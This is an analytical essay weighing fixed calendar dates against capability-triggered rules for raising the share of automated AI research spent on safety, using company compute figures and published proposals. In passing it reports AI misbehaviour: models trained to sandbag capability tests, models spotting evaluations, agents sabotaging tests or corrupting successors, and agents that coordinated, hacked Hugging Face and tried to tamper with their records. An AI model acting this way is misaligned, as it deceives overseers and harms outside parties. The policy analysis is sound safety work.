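# Fixed dates or event triggers for raising the safety share of automated AI research

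## What is being scheduled, and why the timing matters

AI companies now use their own AI systems to do much of the research that produces the next systems. Most of this work is capability research, meant to make the systems more capable. Some of it is safety research, such as testing whether a model hides its aims, meant to make them less dangerous. The safety share is the fraction of this research that goes to safety, and each company sets its own.

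Several proposals published in 2026 would devote a larger share of AI companies' computing power to safety research. A company could schedule the increases for fixed dates, such as 1 January, regardless of what has happened by then. Or it could wait for a measured event, such as a model reaching a set level of ability.

### How AI systems do AI research

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides the agents' part in AI research into execution, review and decisions. Agents have taken over the most work in execution. They write most of the research code, generate and filter training data for new models, and supply the scores that steer a model during training. They also do most of the review. At Anthropic,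 the company behind the Claude models, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent work a week, and people read about 50 of them. Agents have taken over the least in decisions, where people still choose the broad research directions and approve the costly training runs and the releases.

Some of the most detailed public numbers come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. The company graded its research work on a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. The scale runs from AL0, where no AI is involved, to AL5, where an AI system finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution to use without human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person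 supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, as Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

OpenAI describes its progress in other terms. In *Research Acceleration*, also from September 2026, it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By November, according to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of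 human labour.

Both companies took these measurements themselves. Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records, and OpenAI judged whether its own system qualified as an intern. There is no common scale for comparing 26 percent of work "led" with 5.7 agent-days per human day.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the AI evaluation nonprofit METR saw internal data and interviewed staff. Pistillo and colleagues report METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that the company's internal AI systems are likely contributing to that. An agency story that ran as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) made the broader claim that Anthropic now develops its systems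 about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

However, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes in a 2026 report on automated AI research that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up in capability growth as of August. Both findings may be true, since METR saw scores for unreleased models at a single company. But it would be rash to assume that the jump from under 1 to 26 percent means an equal jump in the speed of progress.

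Agents can already do some safety research. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models had to propose and test hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models reached a 97 percent performance improvement, against 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. This is one project, run by the company that makes the models, on a problem where performance could be scored, but it suggests that a larger safety share would produce some real safety research.

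### The safety share as a fraction

The safety share is s = S / T, where S is the amount of safety work and T is a stated total. A promise to raise s means little until the company has said what counts toward S and T.

The total used to calculate the safety share could be automated research labour, meaning the research work that AI systems do. A company can measure this labour in agent-hours or in compute, the processing power that runs the agents. The choice matters because an hour of a small model counts the same in agent-hours as an hour of the largest one. The total could also be all research compute, including experiments that people direct, or all of the company's compute, including what it uses to serve customers.

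The effect of a pledge of "20 percent for safety" depends on which compute it covers. In a sample week, 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety, according to company figures reported by Mint. For the research that AI systems drove, the share was about 12 percent. If research took half of the company's compute, an assumption made only for illustration, the same safety work would be 3 percent of the total. With the totals held fixed, the pledge would require two-thirds more safety compute if it covered only AI-driven research, more than three times as much if it covered all research and development, and nearly seven times as much if it covered all of the company's compute.

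A safety share measured against all compute also changes for reasons unrelated to research. If customer demand doubles and the company buys chips to meet it, the safety share falls even though no researcher, human or AI, has changed what they do.

Limiting capability research doesn't settle how much compute goes to safety either. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log and disclose their compute by use, and give two example disclosures. Capability research takes 66 percent of compute without pacing (deliberately slowing that research) and 20 percent with it. In the paced example, customers get 51 percent, which leaves 29 percent for everything else, including safety. Customers must receive at least 17 of the 46 percentage points that capability research gives up, because all other uses together had only 34 percent in the unpaced example.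 A company could therefore cut capability research by more than two-thirds and still raise its safety share only modestly.

Anthropic excluded compute that advanced safety and capability equally from the numerator, counting it as capability work, and called its figures conservative for that reason, The Indian Express reported in *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. Westover and Sheffield (2026) take a similar approach in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, where they would rather mistake harmless work for capability research than the reverse. Another company could classify the same work differently and report a larger safety share.

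Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have confirmed the 6 and 12 percent figures. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR's assessment was supposed to include a check of the compute that goes to safety, but this was dropped midway.

### Two kinds of rule

Let s(t) be the safety share at time t. Under a calendar schedule, the company commits to keeping s(t) at or above f(t), a function of the date alone that the company fixes on the day of adoption. A hypothetical schedule might require at least 12 percent until the end of 2026, 20 percent from 1 January 2027 and 30 percent from 1 July 2027.

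An event trigger is a commitment that s(t) will be at least g(m(t)), where m(t) is the latest value of some measurement, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities or the portion of research that AI systems lead. For example, a company might promise a safety share of at least 12 percent while AI systems lead less than half of its research, and at least 30 percent once they lead half or more. Anthropic's August figure was 26 percent, so the 12 percent minimum would still apply. The drafter also has to decide whether the required share may fall if the measurement does. If it may not, g depends on the highest value of m so far.

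Under the schedule, anyone can work out today what share will apply on 1 July 2027, but no one knows how capable AI systems will be by then. The trigger ties the share to the state of the technology without fixing a date. If the future path of m were known, the two would be equivalent, because g(m(t)) could be written as a schedule of dates. The choice therefore depends on how uncertain that path is, how reliable the measurement is, and which kind of promise a company is more likely to keep.

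Both rules need a reliable reading of s. The trigger needs a reliable reading of m as well.

Existing proposals resemble event triggers or standing minimums more than fixed dates. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support the development of tools for pacing automated AI research. IFP turned that request into an if-then rule. Policymakers would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would shift resources out of those activities. The resources could go to research that makes further automation safer, or to spreading existing AI capabilities more widely. This event trigger could therefore fire without raising the safety share, if the freed compute went to customers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes compute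 floors, which are required minimum shares for stated uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) summarises the plan as one floor for customers, another for transparent safety research, and a monthly ceiling on risk.

There is no sign in these proposals, or in press coverage of safety compute since mid-September 2026, that any company or legislature has adopted a calendar schedule for the safety share. This is fairly weak evidence that none has, because companies disclose such things voluntarily and sporadically and could have undisclosed internal targets. OpenAI has published a month by which it wants an automated AI researcher, but no comparable target for safety has surfaced.

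### Why the share would rise instead of staying fixed

A company could avoid the question of when to raise the safety share by setting one share now and keeping it. If automated research labour grows tenfold, a constant 12 percent share provides ten times as many hours of safety work, and capability research still gets 88 hours for every 12 spent on safety. Anyone arguing for a rising share therefore has to show that safety work should grow faster than capability research, not just that it should grow.

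In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI systems speed up capability research. In the other, safe access to those systems improves people's ability to handle them. He fears that the capability loop could run on fast, plentiful AI labour while safety work still waits on slow, scarce humans. By itself, this is a reason to put some AI labour on safety research, but a constant share would do that.

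In Carlsmith's account, much capability research is easy to judge because a number either goes up or doesn't. Empirical alignment research (experiments on whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) is harder to judge, though people can evaluate it much as they do ordinary science. Conceptual alignment research is harder still, because there is often nothing to check it against except more thinking. Carlsmith expects automated empirical work to help build methods for checking conceptual work. If he is right, the amount of safety labour a company can use well starts small and grows. A very high safety share today might mostly produce research that nobody can assess.

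The stakes also change as more AI research is automated. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that delegating AI development to AI systems, taken far enough and given enough compute, points to a system that designs its own successor, though this is not inevitable. Pistillo and colleagues worry that, before that point, an agent with aims its developers did not intend could influence the training of later models or sabotage the tests meant to detect those aims, and that it could do more harm once agents also decide which experiments to run. A safety share that seemed adequate when AI systems led 1 percent of the research may not be adequate when they lead 26 or 80 percent.

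Gan's economic model covers the takeoff period, the time from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, safety research builds knowledge that lowers later hazard, so early work gives protection in every later stage. Gan finds that when the extra safety compute comes from customers, it should be front-loaded relative to customer use, at least under his baseline assumptions about timing. He also finds that, among the constant-share rules he tested, committing before anyone knows how well safety research will work loses little, unless the safety work also advances capability. Both results are about a stylised company with assumed parameters, but they count against raising the safety share so slowly that it reaches its full level only when takeoff is nearly over.

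Carlsmith's and Gan's arguments are compatible if the safety share stays moderate while agents are still poor at safety research, then jumps at or before the start of takeoff. In that case, the timing of the jump matters more than the rate of any gradual increase, and a fixed date and an event trigger are two ways to set that timing.

A company that waits to decide until the safety share most needs to rise is also likely to be deciding when its agents are most valuable to capability research. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a research process runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so each further step towards full automation brings a greater speed-up than the last, and a company that holds back gives up more and more. They cite Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. Their point concerns companies that hold back on automation,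 but the same pressure would apply to a company that has to move agents from capability research to safety.

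## The case for fixed dates

A company that adopts a calendar schedule sets its safety share early, before it knows how valuable its agents will be to capability research. It also gives up less than you would expect from the percentages, because the total labour grows so quickly.

### An example schedule

Suppose a company promises to use 10 percent of its automated research labour for safety from 1 January 2027, and to raise that share by 5 points each quarter until it reaches 30 percent on 1 January 2028. Suppose also that its total automated research labour starts at 100 units and doubles every six months.

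| Date | Safety share | Total labour | Safety labour | All other research | Other research if the share stayed at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 10% | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 April 2027 | 15% | 141 | 21 | 120 | 127 |
| 1 July 2027 | 20% | 200 | 40 | 160 | 180 |
| 1 October 2027 | 25% | 283 | 71 | 212 | 255 |
| 1 January 2028 | 30% | 400 | 120 | 280 | 360 |

Safety labour grows from 10 to 120 units, and all other research, most of it capability research, still grows from 90 to 280. A rising safety share therefore need not slow capability research below its present pace, though it does make it slower than it would be under a constant share. By January 2028, other research has 22 percent less labour than if the safety share had stayed at 10 percent, and it reaches 280 units a little over two months later. Its pace probably falls by less than its labour. In Gan's model, the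 pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute. On that assumption, capability research would run about 12 percent slower in January 2028 than under the constant share.

All this depends on growth in total labour. If it stayed at 100 units, other research would fall from 90 to 70. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute doubled about every six months in the year to mid-2026, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion, but Gan calls this a fast case and notes that spending isn't the same as physical compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives an estimate for training, research and internal use that rises even faster, from at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.93 billion a year later. This growth may not last. Epoch AI expects that the top companies could take up a much larger part of the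 world's AI compute within a few years, after which they could grow only about as fast as total production. But the example allows for much slower growth. If total labour took two years to double, other research would still rise from 90 units to 99 by the end of 2027.

The first step might require no change from a company like Anthropic, which already reports using about 12 percent of its compute for AI-driven research on safety. The schedule would start to require changes in April 2027.

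The closest published proposal has steps but no dates. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would start with a floor of about 5 percent of all compute for "transparent" safety research, for which companies publish the results and most of the code. Regulators could tolerate it if all of that 5 percent in effect went to capability research. They would adjust the rules until the floor produced safety progress without much capability progress, and then raise it to, say, 25 percent. Customers would get at least 70 percent. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research, so safety would receive at least five-sixths of all research compute, far more than in the example above. But the floor would rise from 5 to 25 percent only after someone judged that the arrangement was working.

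### No threshold to agree on

An event trigger takes effect only once somebody establishes that AI systems have reached the threshold. The AI Futures Project is confident that strong restraint on capability research would be good from roughly Automated Coder onwards, but it warns that AI systems may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time people agree that Automated Coder has arrived. The group's members give median estimates for its arrival that range from 2027 to 2030, and people with such different expectations may well interpret the same evidence differently.

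Much of the evidence is also private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relies substantially on non-public material, including internal evaluation suites and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR could question Anthropic about some of this material, but a legislator or a rival usually can't. With a fixed date such as 1 July 2027, no one needs this evidence to know when the safety share is due to rise.

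The argument depends on people agreeing on the dates, and IFP gives a reason to doubt that they can. Some of the dispute about pacing comes from different predictions of how far automation will go, and IFP thinks concrete thresholds might let the two camps compromise. Someone who expects full automation to take decades can readily accept a trigger because he doubts it will ever be met. Under the example schedule, however, the requirements start in April 2027 whether or not he is right.

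IFP is probably right that a trigger is easier to adopt. But the two camps may disagree again later, when they have to decide whether the threshold has been reached, and IFP says that policymakers are poorly equipped to measure these changes. With fixed dates, people have to settle more of the argument at the start. This suits a company, whose management can decide on its own, better than a legislature, which needs votes from people who disagree about timelines.

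### Nothing to gain from a low score

Under an event trigger, a company loses research labour when its model scores high on a capability test, so it has a reason to test late, test gently, or train the model to do badly. The AI Futures Project expects that companies might make their systems underperform on tests of AI research ability. It thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the models on research tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs that the company trained a model to fail.

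Honest tests can also underestimate a model's capabilities. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) warn in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that current evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out. A system that doesn't show the capability in the test may show it in a slightly different setting, or after its developers improve it further. Anthropic tells investors that a model's potential ability to recognize when it is being tested is a "significant limitation" on assessing its safety, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. These errors all make a trigger fire late. Under a calendar schedule, test results don't affect the safety share, so the company gains nothing by lowering them.

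The AI Futures Project makes a similar choice in another proposal, which limits the models that companies may use for AI research. It suggests allowing only models that finished training at least some set time earlier, perhaps nine months, and describes a cap on capability scores as the more complicated alternative. An auditor can look up when a training run ended, while a score depends on how hard the tester tried. The proposal relies on dates for much the same reason a calendar schedule does, although it isn't one, since the permitted models improve as the technology does.

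The argument assumes that a company unable to avoid the increase won't evade it instead, for example by relabelling capability work as safety work. That assumption may be wrong, but a company could also relabel work under an event trigger once the trigger had fired. A fixed date therefore still removes one way of cheating without creating this one.

A fixed schedule also gives companies less reason to run capability tests. They would still need the tests to decide what to release, and a regulator that adopts a schedule should require companies to keep running them.

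### Time to prepare

*We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal essay by a member of Apollo Research, lists things that powerful AI may not speed up much. A single improvement in hardware or physical security can take months or years, and so can a change in an organisation's culture, especially towards habits closer to a military's than a start-up's. Safety teams may also need large amounts of compute when everyone in the company wants it, and according to the essay, winning support for this will probably take a lot of internal preparation.

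It recommends that before a new model arrives, a safety team have tests ready for whether the model hides its abilities, whether it is badly misaligned, and whether it can be trusted to monitor other models. The team would also prepare automated procedures, such as one that searches for weaknesses in a system, for the model to start on once it passed the tests. Researchers would write many well-defined project proposals in advance, with measures of success that are hard to game. A company that raised its safety share to 30 percent without this preparation would have few good tasks to give its many agents.

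With a fixed date, managers know when these things must be finished. A date can also help with buying chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) notes that the company must book much of its capacity years in advance. With a lead time of 12 to 18 months, a company would order chips for January 2028 between July 2026 and January 2027. If it already had a schedule, it could order enough for safety and its other plans. But the case for lead time is weaker for chips than for people. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared resource, so it could presumably move existing chips to safety research much faster than it could build a team to use them.

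A company could also prepare for an event trigger, but it is hard to defend a budget for an event that may come in 2027 or 2030. A budget for a date next January is easier to defend. A fixed date has this advantage only if managers believe the company will keep it. If they expect the company to postpone it, they will put off hiring, and the lack of staff will then become a reason to postpone.

Preparation can also go to waste. The same essay predicts that AI systems as capable as top human researchers will make almost all of it obsolete, and describes the main hoped-for benefit as a head start of some months or years. Bengio and colleagues accept such waste because they judge that being unprepared is far worse than preparing too early.

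A related worry is that a company has to choose the percentages before it knows how well safety research will work. Gan found that committing early raises the probability of catastrophe only slightly, unless safety work also advances capability. In the ten cases without that side effect, the fixed rule left the probability at most 0.28 percentage points higher than a fully informed choice would have. With the side effect, the gap reached 5.90 points under his main assumptions. These rules hold the share constant, so the result applies only loosely to a schedule of rising shares. It suggests that a company should worry less about whether to choose 25 or 30 percent than about whether its "safety" projects also make its models more capable.

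### A missed date is easy to see

A fixed date tells outsiders when they can check whether a company has kept its promise. On the example schedule, anyone can ask on 1 July 2027 whether the company's safety share is at least 20 percent. Under a trigger, outsiders first have to find out whether the condition holds, and the company can keep saying that it doesn't yet. The AI Futures Project likes compute shares partly because they are "quantitative and verifiable", and says corrupt enforcement is easier to catch with them than with risk assessments, which depend on an assessor's judgement. Those advantages apply to any compute floor, whether a date or a trigger brings it into effect.

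For now this advantage is mostly hypothetical, because outsiders can't see the share. Gan quotes Anthropic's registration statement, in which the company says it assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and he points out that the company's 6 percent estimate for safety relies on best-effort labels. Tom's Hardware found no explanation in the filing of how the company divides compute between training, research and customers. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides for independent auditors, but Gan observes that it sets no amount of compute for safety research.

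A schedule could make up for some of this by requiring the company to publish an audited safety share on each date. A missing figure would then be a breach that anyone could see without access to the company's records. The example schedule would produce five such figures in its first twelve months, whereas OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then was spread over four years.

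### One date for several companies

A company that raises its safety share alone may fall behind. Under the square-root assumption, a company that followed the example schedule would do capability research about 12 percent more slowly in January 2028 than an otherwise identical rival that stayed at 10 percent. Anthropic has made a similar point about slowing down in general. The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude* quotes the company as saying that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced companies, and reports its warning that a unilateral one could backfire. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the registration statement to mean that the company will let in outside evaluators on its own but wants any further pacing to cover the whole industry.

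Rivals can agree on a date without showing each other how capable their next models are. To share a trigger, they would need a common test of those unreleased models and some way to trust each other's results. With a date, they would still have to agree on what counts as safety work and let an auditor check how much of their automated research goes to it. The AI Futures Project also notes that a slowdown based on compute applies to all frontier companies equally, which makes it hard for a government to use the rule against a company it dislikes.

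A shared date won't suit every company equally, though. Suppose one company reaches Automated Coder in mid-2027 and another a year later. On the example schedule, both would have a 20 percent safety share in July 2027, which could be too little for the leader and more than the follower needs at that point. The follower might reasonably object that it is diverting research to address a danger the leader creates. A shared date also doesn't stop a company from waiting to see whether the others comply. The argument works best for companies at a similar stage that already want to raise their safety shares and hold back mainly because their rivals might not do the same.

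### One-third, but by when?

Bengio and colleagues made the best-known call for a larger share in *Science* in May 2024. They ask major technology companies and public funders to allocate at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They argue that many problems remain open, that more computing power alone is not expected to solve them, and that they receive too little work. They cite estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety.

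The proposal sets no date for reaching its one-third share. Anthropic's figures for July 2026, more than two and a half years after the paper first appeared, put safety at about 6 percent of research and development compute. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the one-third is a share of the whole budget and also covers ethical use, but the gap is large. If a company raised safety's share from 6 percent to one-third overnight without adding compute, all other research would lose 29 percent of its compute. Without a date, a company can sincerely support the proposal and still postpone that cut.

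Fixed dates would divide the increase into steps that growth could cover. The example schedule reaches 30 percent in January 2028, and another 5-point step would take it past one-third that April. Dates would also show much earlier whether a company was on course. A company still at 12 percent in July 2027 would be 8 points below its 20 percent target, with nine months left to catch up. The percentages would need their own justification, since Bengio and colleagues argue for one-third of a budget, not one-third of the work that AI agents do.

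For government requirements, they want policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, rather than on fixed dates, so that the rules tighten if progress is fast and relax if it slows.

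## The case for event triggers

A company that sets dates for raising its safety share has to guess when AI systems will become dangerous. If the danger comes sooner than expected, the share will be too low. If it comes much later or never, the company will have given up capability research for little benefit. People who favour event triggers would avoid the guess by tying the share to what AI systems can do.

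### Danger follows capability

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe how automated research could weaken human control. Agents could corrupt the training of their successors, and people who do less of the research could lose the expertise to notice. Both dangers grow as agents become more capable and companies trust them with more, and these changes don't follow a timetable. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, want policymakers to prepare measures in advance and put them into effect as evidence emerges.

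Nobody knows how fast capabilities would grow once AI systems did all AI research. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much adding labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With full automation, E grows in proportion to A. Progress then accelerates if r = λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, and at those values progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But the 90 percent intervals for two of the three subfields extend below 1, in one case to 0.38.

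A calendar schedule has to be set for one of these futures. A trigger tied to the pace of progress would raise the safety share if progress accelerated and leave it unchanged if progress slowed.

A trigger can also take effect sooner than a cautious schedule. The hypothetical trigger requires a 30 percent safety share once AI systems lead half of a company's research. If the AI-led portion of Anthropic's research kept rising from 26 percent in August 2026 at the recent rate of about 25 percentage points every six months, it would pass half around February 2027. The company would then have to meet the 30 percent requirement about eleven months earlier than on the example schedule. If the AI-led portion levelled off at 40 percent, the trigger would never fire.

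The AI Futures Project makes a related objection to holding capability research to a constant percentage of compute, because most of the time gained would come while AI systems were still relatively weak. The group cares most about slowing down late in the takeoff period, when haste is riskier and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research. It also points out that some events call for a specific response. For example, a company that catches a model trying to pass its own aims on to the next one should stop using the model until it has a good remedy. A trigger could at least reassign agents to investigate the problem immediately, which a safety share scheduled to rise next January would not do.

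### Little cost if progress stalls

IFP wants near-term policies to have few downsides, or to bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely. It thinks full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their present rate, for example because the research runs short of compute. If total labour stayed at 100 units, the example schedule would still assign 30 of them to safety by January 2028. A company with a 12 percent minimum and a trigger that had not fired could keep 88 units for other research, 18 more than under the schedule. IFP sees slowing that research as a loss, because more advanced AI could bring economic growth and new cures.

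A trigger requires the company to pay for tests and prepare for a change that may never come. Present dangers would also remain if AI progress stalled. Chan and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents separate tests of their hacking ability. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. A trigger that depends only on new capabilities would not respond to an incident like this, so a careful drafter would let incidents fire it too.

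### Agreement without a shared forecast

The hope that people with different forecasts can agree on a trigger goes back at least to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), and IFP shares it. People who expect a dangerous capability soon also expect the trigger to bring in safeguards soon, while sceptics expect to do little more than run the tests.

Suppose a trigger would raise the safety share by 18 points, from 12 to 30 percent. One manager puts the chance that it will fire by 2028 at 90 percent, and another puts it at 10 percent. The first therefore expects an average increase of about 16 points, and the second about 2. A fixed date would make the full 18-point increase certain for both, which would give the second manager a much stronger reason to refuse.

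For much the same reason, the AI Futures Project expects sceptics to be open to its proposed limit on the age of models used for AI research. The limit slows progress most if takeoff is fast, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself think they have little to lose.

### If-then commitments

AI companies have used triggers since 2023, but for safeguards, not research labour. These if-then commitments have the form "if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place", usually with a promise to delay the model until they are. Bengio and colleagues asked major companies to publish such commitments promptly, to cover the period until regulation was complete. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer would have to make sure that users couldn't reliably get this help and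 that terrorists were highly unlikely to steal the model.

Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy, built on commitments of this kind, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks within months, and sixteen companies had promised to write one by early 2025. In a review of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that the prospect of a stricter standard pushed it to develop better filters to block help with weapons, and that it put the standard into effect in May 2025. So a voluntary trigger has worked at least once. Anthropic has since narrowed the commitment to pause that *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes as part of the old policy. It has also kept revising the policy, and the most recent version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (Anthropic, 2026), took effect in April.

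This history only partly supports a trigger for the safety share. A filter protects people as soon as the company switches it on, but new research may take months to produce anything useful. A trigger for the safety share should therefore fire earlier than a trigger for safeguards against the same danger.

### Thresholds and reallocation

IFP's proposal is the published plan closest to an event trigger for research labour. Its if-then rule first specifies which research is risky, which could be research above a certain speed or on particular capabilities.

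IFP gives several example thresholds without endorsing any of them. One is a set rate of improvement from each model to the next. Another would be met when an AI system finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, and a third when a system can be used to make an effective biological weapon cheaply with equipment anyone can buy. A threshold for misaligned behaviour could depend on a company's internal tests or on the total harm from incidents over some period.

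Once a company crossed a threshold, governments would need to offer it incentives to redirect its researchers and compute. Chan and colleagues list tax breaks, prizes, grants of compute and advance promises to buy the results as incentives for safety research. IFP would also let the freed resources go to making society more resilient, but only work on the models themselves clearly raises the safety share. Better vaccines, for example, might reduce the harm from an AI-designed virus without making the AI system less dangerous.

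IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for evaluating AI systems, to set out the details in guidelines, with advice from companies and outside evaluators. The guidelines would cover how to divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment, and how to move people and compute without ruining the companies commercially.

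Officials have to use their judgement at every stage of this plan, to decide which research is risky, where to set the thresholds and whether a company has crossed one. A breach would then only "trigger consideration of efforts to reallocate resources". IFP doesn't think that today's automation justifies reallocation, and it values the guidelines mainly for the planning involved. That is reasonable for a government that doesn't yet know what it would want to do. A company that adopted the plan to bind itself would have to commit to reallocating a specific percentage of its resources.

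### Compute floors that rise in steps

At full size, the AI Futures Project's compute floors would reserve 70 percent of a company's compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research.

These are very large changes. If research takes half of Anthropic's compute, as in the earlier illustration, its safety work uses about 3 percent of the total and its other research about 47 percent. The opening safety floor of about 5 percent would require two-thirds more safety compute, and the full floor more than eight times as much. Other research would shrink from 47 percent to 5 percent. A company would be unlikely to promise such a cut for a fixed date, when it might be unnecessary. The cut is easier to defend as a response to a danger that has already appeared.

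The group models the full floors as starting at Automated Coder, its name for an AI that fully automates software engineering, and finds that they slow later progress. It describes Automated Coder as the point where companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. No company is going to test this directly, so someone will have to infer from other evidence whether that point has been reached.

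The safety floor would rise from about 5 to 25 percent only after regulators judged that it was working. They would then keep adjusting the floors according to measurements of AI capability, such as an index that combines many benchmark scores.

The judgement that the floor is working has no deadline. In one example, the group assumes that takeoff would last a year and a half without restrictions. If regulators introduced the 5 percent floor at Automated Coder and took six months to get the rules right, a third of that time would pass before the floor rose, unless the customer floor had already slowed capability research. The group also worries that a government planning to wait for Automated Coder may change its mind before then. Some of the group's members would start strong restraint today, while others think this would do little or no good.

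### What a trigger needs in order to work

A working trigger needs a valid measure, frequent testing, someone who must declare the result, and labour that is ready to move.

The measure has to track the danger closely enough that people will act on it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets a threshold for AI research at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. No test can show this directly, because someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without the model. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and how fast algorithms become more efficient, though they concede that defining an intelligence explosion precisely is "tricky".

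Anthropic has found that thresholds are hard to apply even when they are narrower. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, so Anthropic introduced the safeguards as a precaution.

The Carnegie Endowment recommends a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when tests suggest that a capability is near. For instance, if the concern is AI systems leading half of the research, the safety share could rise when they lead 40 percent. But a trigger with a buffer will sometimes fire for a danger that never arrives, so it loses part of its advantage over a fixed date. It is also hard to know how large the buffer should be. Anthropic dropped a fixed sixfold buffer in 2024 because, according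 to its policy's changelog, the science of testing was too immature for it to know the right margin.

Testing has to be frequent because a trigger can't respond to a change that nobody has measured. The time between tests adds to the detection lag, which is the delay between a dangerous capability arriving and the trigger taking effect. In the same 2024 revision, Anthropic lengthened the interval for its comprehensive assessments from three months of improvements to six, with an earlier assessment if a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Under the shorter interval, its teams had to choose frequent tests over thorough ones. But in 2026, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads grew from almost nothing to a quarter within six months.

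The problem would get worse as progress accelerated. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, software quality first doubles in 4.5 months after full automation, and each later doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If a company tested every six months, software quality would double more than once before the first test and more than twice between the first and second. Anthropic's laboratory studies of biological risk already take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company could check simple indicators every month and save the slow studies for when those indicators neared the threshold, but the indicators would have to be good enough to give a warning.

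Someone must also be responsible for declaring that the model has crossed the threshold. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then report to the board and to a separate trust that oversees the company. In some cases an outside reviewer publishes a commentary. This leaves the decision with people who would have to explain to their colleagues why capability research was losing its agents.

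*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates what can happen without such a duty. It imagines triggers that someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears to deceive people, argues that AI systems have since met or nearly met all of them, and concludes that companies should pause. That conclusion relies on hindsight, because nobody signed those triggers, and anyone who had might have revised them later. In 2024, Anthropic revised its threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt on their own, so that reaching it would prompt only further tests and faster preparation. Still, a threshold could plausibly pass unnoticed if nobody had to announce it.

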